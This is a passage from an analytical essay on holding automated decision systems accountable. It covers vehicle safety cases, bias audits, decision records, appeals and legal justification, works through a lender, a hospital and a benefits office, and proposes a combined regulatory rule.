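The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It cites research by the US driverless taxi operator Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. British trials are far too small to produce figures like that before approval. If careful drivers had one serious crash every 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe.

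Developers will therefore rely partly on a safety case. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. A UN forum took the same approach in the first global rules for fully automated driving, adopted on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, monitor them after release and fit them with data recorders. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, while the British government gave early 2027 as the likely date. The dates may differ because the forum adopted two separate regulations.

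A safety case is an argument by a company that wants approval, so requiring one could reward persuasive writing, just as requiring an explanation could. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence from the Department for Transport similarly complained that the government would rely too heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases, and compared this unfavourably with how it regulates medicines. Others doubted that structured tests could reproduce real roads, or wanted companies to report every near miss. An authority can at least repeat some of the tests and compare the company's predictions with what happens on the road.

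Monitoring works unusually well for vehicles because a crash is hard to overlook. A wrongly refused benefit claim is much easier to miss.

### Audits, records and appeals

An independent auditor can look for bias without understanding the model, by comparing error rates between groups or by changing one characteristic, such as sex, and running the system again. Error rates are harder to estimate for small groups. If a lender's system wrongly refuses 10 of the 50 creditworthy applicants with irregular incomes in the auditor's sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. With 80 wrong refusals out of 400, the range narrows to about 16% to 24%. The auditor must also know who belongs to each group, but many lenders do not record their customers' race or disability.

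An audit requirement can fail for simpler reasons. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found audit reports from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the rest were breaking the law.

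Organisations could also have to keep records that let someone reconstruct a decision. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, instructions, settings or thresholds behind a particular result. Suppose the invented lender raises its cut-off from 45 to 50 in June and keeps no record of the change. An applicant who scored 48 in May and was refused by mistake could not prove it in August, because the current system would refuse them too. Good records would let an investigator rerun the May decision, but somebody would have to ask for a review before the mistake could be corrected.

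An appeal to a person can correct a mistake even if nobody understands the system. The person must be able to see the file, consider new evidence and change the result. An appeal achieves little if the official relies on the system's results without being able to explain them. Officials did this in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families.

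Even a good appeal process leaves most errors alone if few people use it:

Share of errors corrected = share of wronged people who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed

If 20% of wrongly refused applicants appeal and 60% of them win, the lender corrects only 12% of its wrong refusals. In medicine, the share who appeal may be close to zero, because a patient whose cancer the system missed has no reason to complain until symptoms appear.

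A system could also be required to decline cases it is unsure about. Suppose it is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. It gets 768 right of the 800 it is confident about, and 132 right of the 200 it is unsure about. If it passes those 200 to staff, it makes 32 errors instead of 100, but total accuracy improves only if the staff get more than 132 of them right. Similarly, one of the draft British principles for vehicles would allow a vehicle to drive itself only within the limits of its design. This condition would not prevent confident mistakes, such as the lender's formula refusing the applicant with the mistyped income. People in unusual circumstances may also wait longer for a decision, because the system is more often unsure about them.

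### Justifying a refusal under the law

Łukasz Górski would keep the duty to give reasons but change what counts as a reason. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, he distinguishes how people reach a decision from how they defend it. A judge has to show that the facts and the law support a ruling, not describe the brain activity that produced it, and cannot simply report that an expert witness decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard. Hatherley (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, similarly complains that in medicine, researchers have concentrated on explanations and neglected justifications.

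European law provides some of the rules a lender would have to cite. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about an applicant's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and only as much as is necessary and proportionate. It also lets applicants express their point of view.

The lender might justify refusing the applicant who scored 38 by saying that the law allows it to consider income and missed payments, that the applicant earns 36,000 and has missed one payment, and that too many borrowers in that position have defaulted for its policy to allow the loan. This is more useful than the arithmetic alone because it gives a reason for the cut-off that the applicant can dispute. The applicant who really earns 63,000 would also spot the typing error.

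Suppose the lender uses a neural network that refused the first applicant because of their postcode. The lender could send the same letter, and every statement in it might be true. Górski says that language models could write "seemingly convincing" justifications, and proposes adding logical rules to make them more reliable. Those rules could prevent false statements about the law or the applicant's file, but they would not reveal that the postcode caused the refusal.

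An auditor could expose the problem by checking whether the lender applied its stated reasons consistently. If the lender approved 30 of 100 applicants who had the same income and payment record and wanted the same loan, the letter must have left something out. An applicant could not check this alone because it requires access to other people's files.

Lending is also a difficult test for the proposal, because lending law regulates which facts a lender may use much more than how much each should count. Benefit law, by contrast, usually specifies who qualifies and for how much, so a justification can clearly fail. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on yearly income averages, but the rules depended on fortnightly income. In 2019, the government conceded in court that it could not base a debt on averages alone. If officials had needed a valid legal justification before sending each demand, they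 should have found the flaw at the start.

### Three cases

The conditions are easier to compare when applied to specific faults. For each of three uses, the next table gives three faults: a wrong rule, wrong data about one person, and a model that fails for one group.

| Fault | Loan refusal | Medical diagnosis | Benefit fraud flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | A missed payment costs 10 points when repayment records support 3 | Asthma counts as lowering the risk from pneumonia | The system spreads yearly income evenly over the year |
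| Wrong data | A clerk mistypes one income | The file contains another patient's blood test | An employer reports one person's wages twice |
| Group failure | The model underrates people with irregular incomes | The model misses more heart attacks in women | The model wrongly flags foreign nationals more often |

The table below shows which of these faults each condition would probably catch without help from the others.

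| Condition | Loan refusal | Medical diagnosis | Benefit fraud flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome tests before use | Rule and group, if the lender tries lending to people it would refuse | Group, and the rule in a clinical trial | Rule and group, if staff investigate a random sample |
| Monitoring after release | Rule and group, if the lender keeps sampling refusals | Rule and group, after harm to some patients | Rule and group, if staff keep sampling |
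| Independent bias audit | Group | Group | Group |
| Records | None | None | None |
| Appeal to a person | Data | Data, if someone notices the mix-up | Data, and the rule if many people win |
| Declining when unsure | Part of the group failure | Part of the group failure | Part of the group failure |
| Faithful explanation | Data | Data, and the rule if a doctor recognises it | Data and rule |
| Justification under the rules | Data | Data, and the rule if medical guidelines contradict it | Data and rule |

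Tests and audits miss errors in individual files because one typing error among 10,000 files barely changes an error rate. People who read explanations can't detect failures that affect a whole group, since each of them sees only one case. They can recognize a wrong rule only if they know a better one, and borrowers usually don't. Keeping records doesn't reveal errors by itself, but without records an appeal may rest only on the conflicting accounts of the applicant and the lender.

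### A combined rule

EFF's *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), a statement by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, demands that systems behind consequential government decisions be "interpretable, explainable and auditable". That would rule out many current systems. A combined rule could instead require each safeguard only where it does some work:

1. *Approval depends on outcomes.* The organisation shows that its system, together with the people who use it, makes few enough harmful errors on new cases with known answers. It reports the results for each group large enough to measure. A good explanation earns no credit at this stage.
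2. *Testing continues after release.* The organisation records the data, model version and settings behind every decision, checks a random sample, and gives independent auditors access.
3. *People who need to contest a decision get faithful reasons.* They receive the data the system used, a true account of what led to the result, and the legal or contractual rule that justifies it. An inspector reruns a sample of decisions to check the account. If the organisation cannot give such reasons, a person decides the case from scratch.
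4. *Explanations for reviewers must expose errors.* The authority scores them by the gap between the right and wrong decisions that reviewers accept. If an explanation does not widen that gap, the organisation can leave it out.

Under this rule, a hospital could use an opaque system to read scans if trials showed that patients benefited. The doctor would still have to justify the treatment to the patient, using the diagnosis and the evidence for each option. The hospital would keep highlighted images if they helped radiologists catch mistakes.

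A benefits office could use an opaque model to choose which claims to investigate, but it could not stop anyone's payments just because the model flagged their claim. An official would first have to find evidence that the claimant had broken a particular rule, and the claimant could respond to that evidence. Being investigated can be stressful, so auditors would also need to check whether the model flagged one group's claims disproportionately.

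The lender would have the most to do. It would have to fund some loans it expected to lose money on, and give every refused applicant reasons that an inspector could verify. With a neural network, it could supply the data and a true counterfactual, but it would struggle to prove that it had named every factor that affected the decision, so it might find a points system cheaper.

The third condition needs a list of the decisions that people must be able to contest, and organisations would lobby to keep theirs off it. The fourth needs a steady supply of new test cases, because reviewers and developers would soon learn to recognise the old ones. The first is hardest to meet where nobody can establish the right answer, even by sampling. A court cannot release defendants at random to find out who would reoffend. For decisions like that, an authority might have to insist on an interpretable model,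 so that people can at least argue about the rule it uses.
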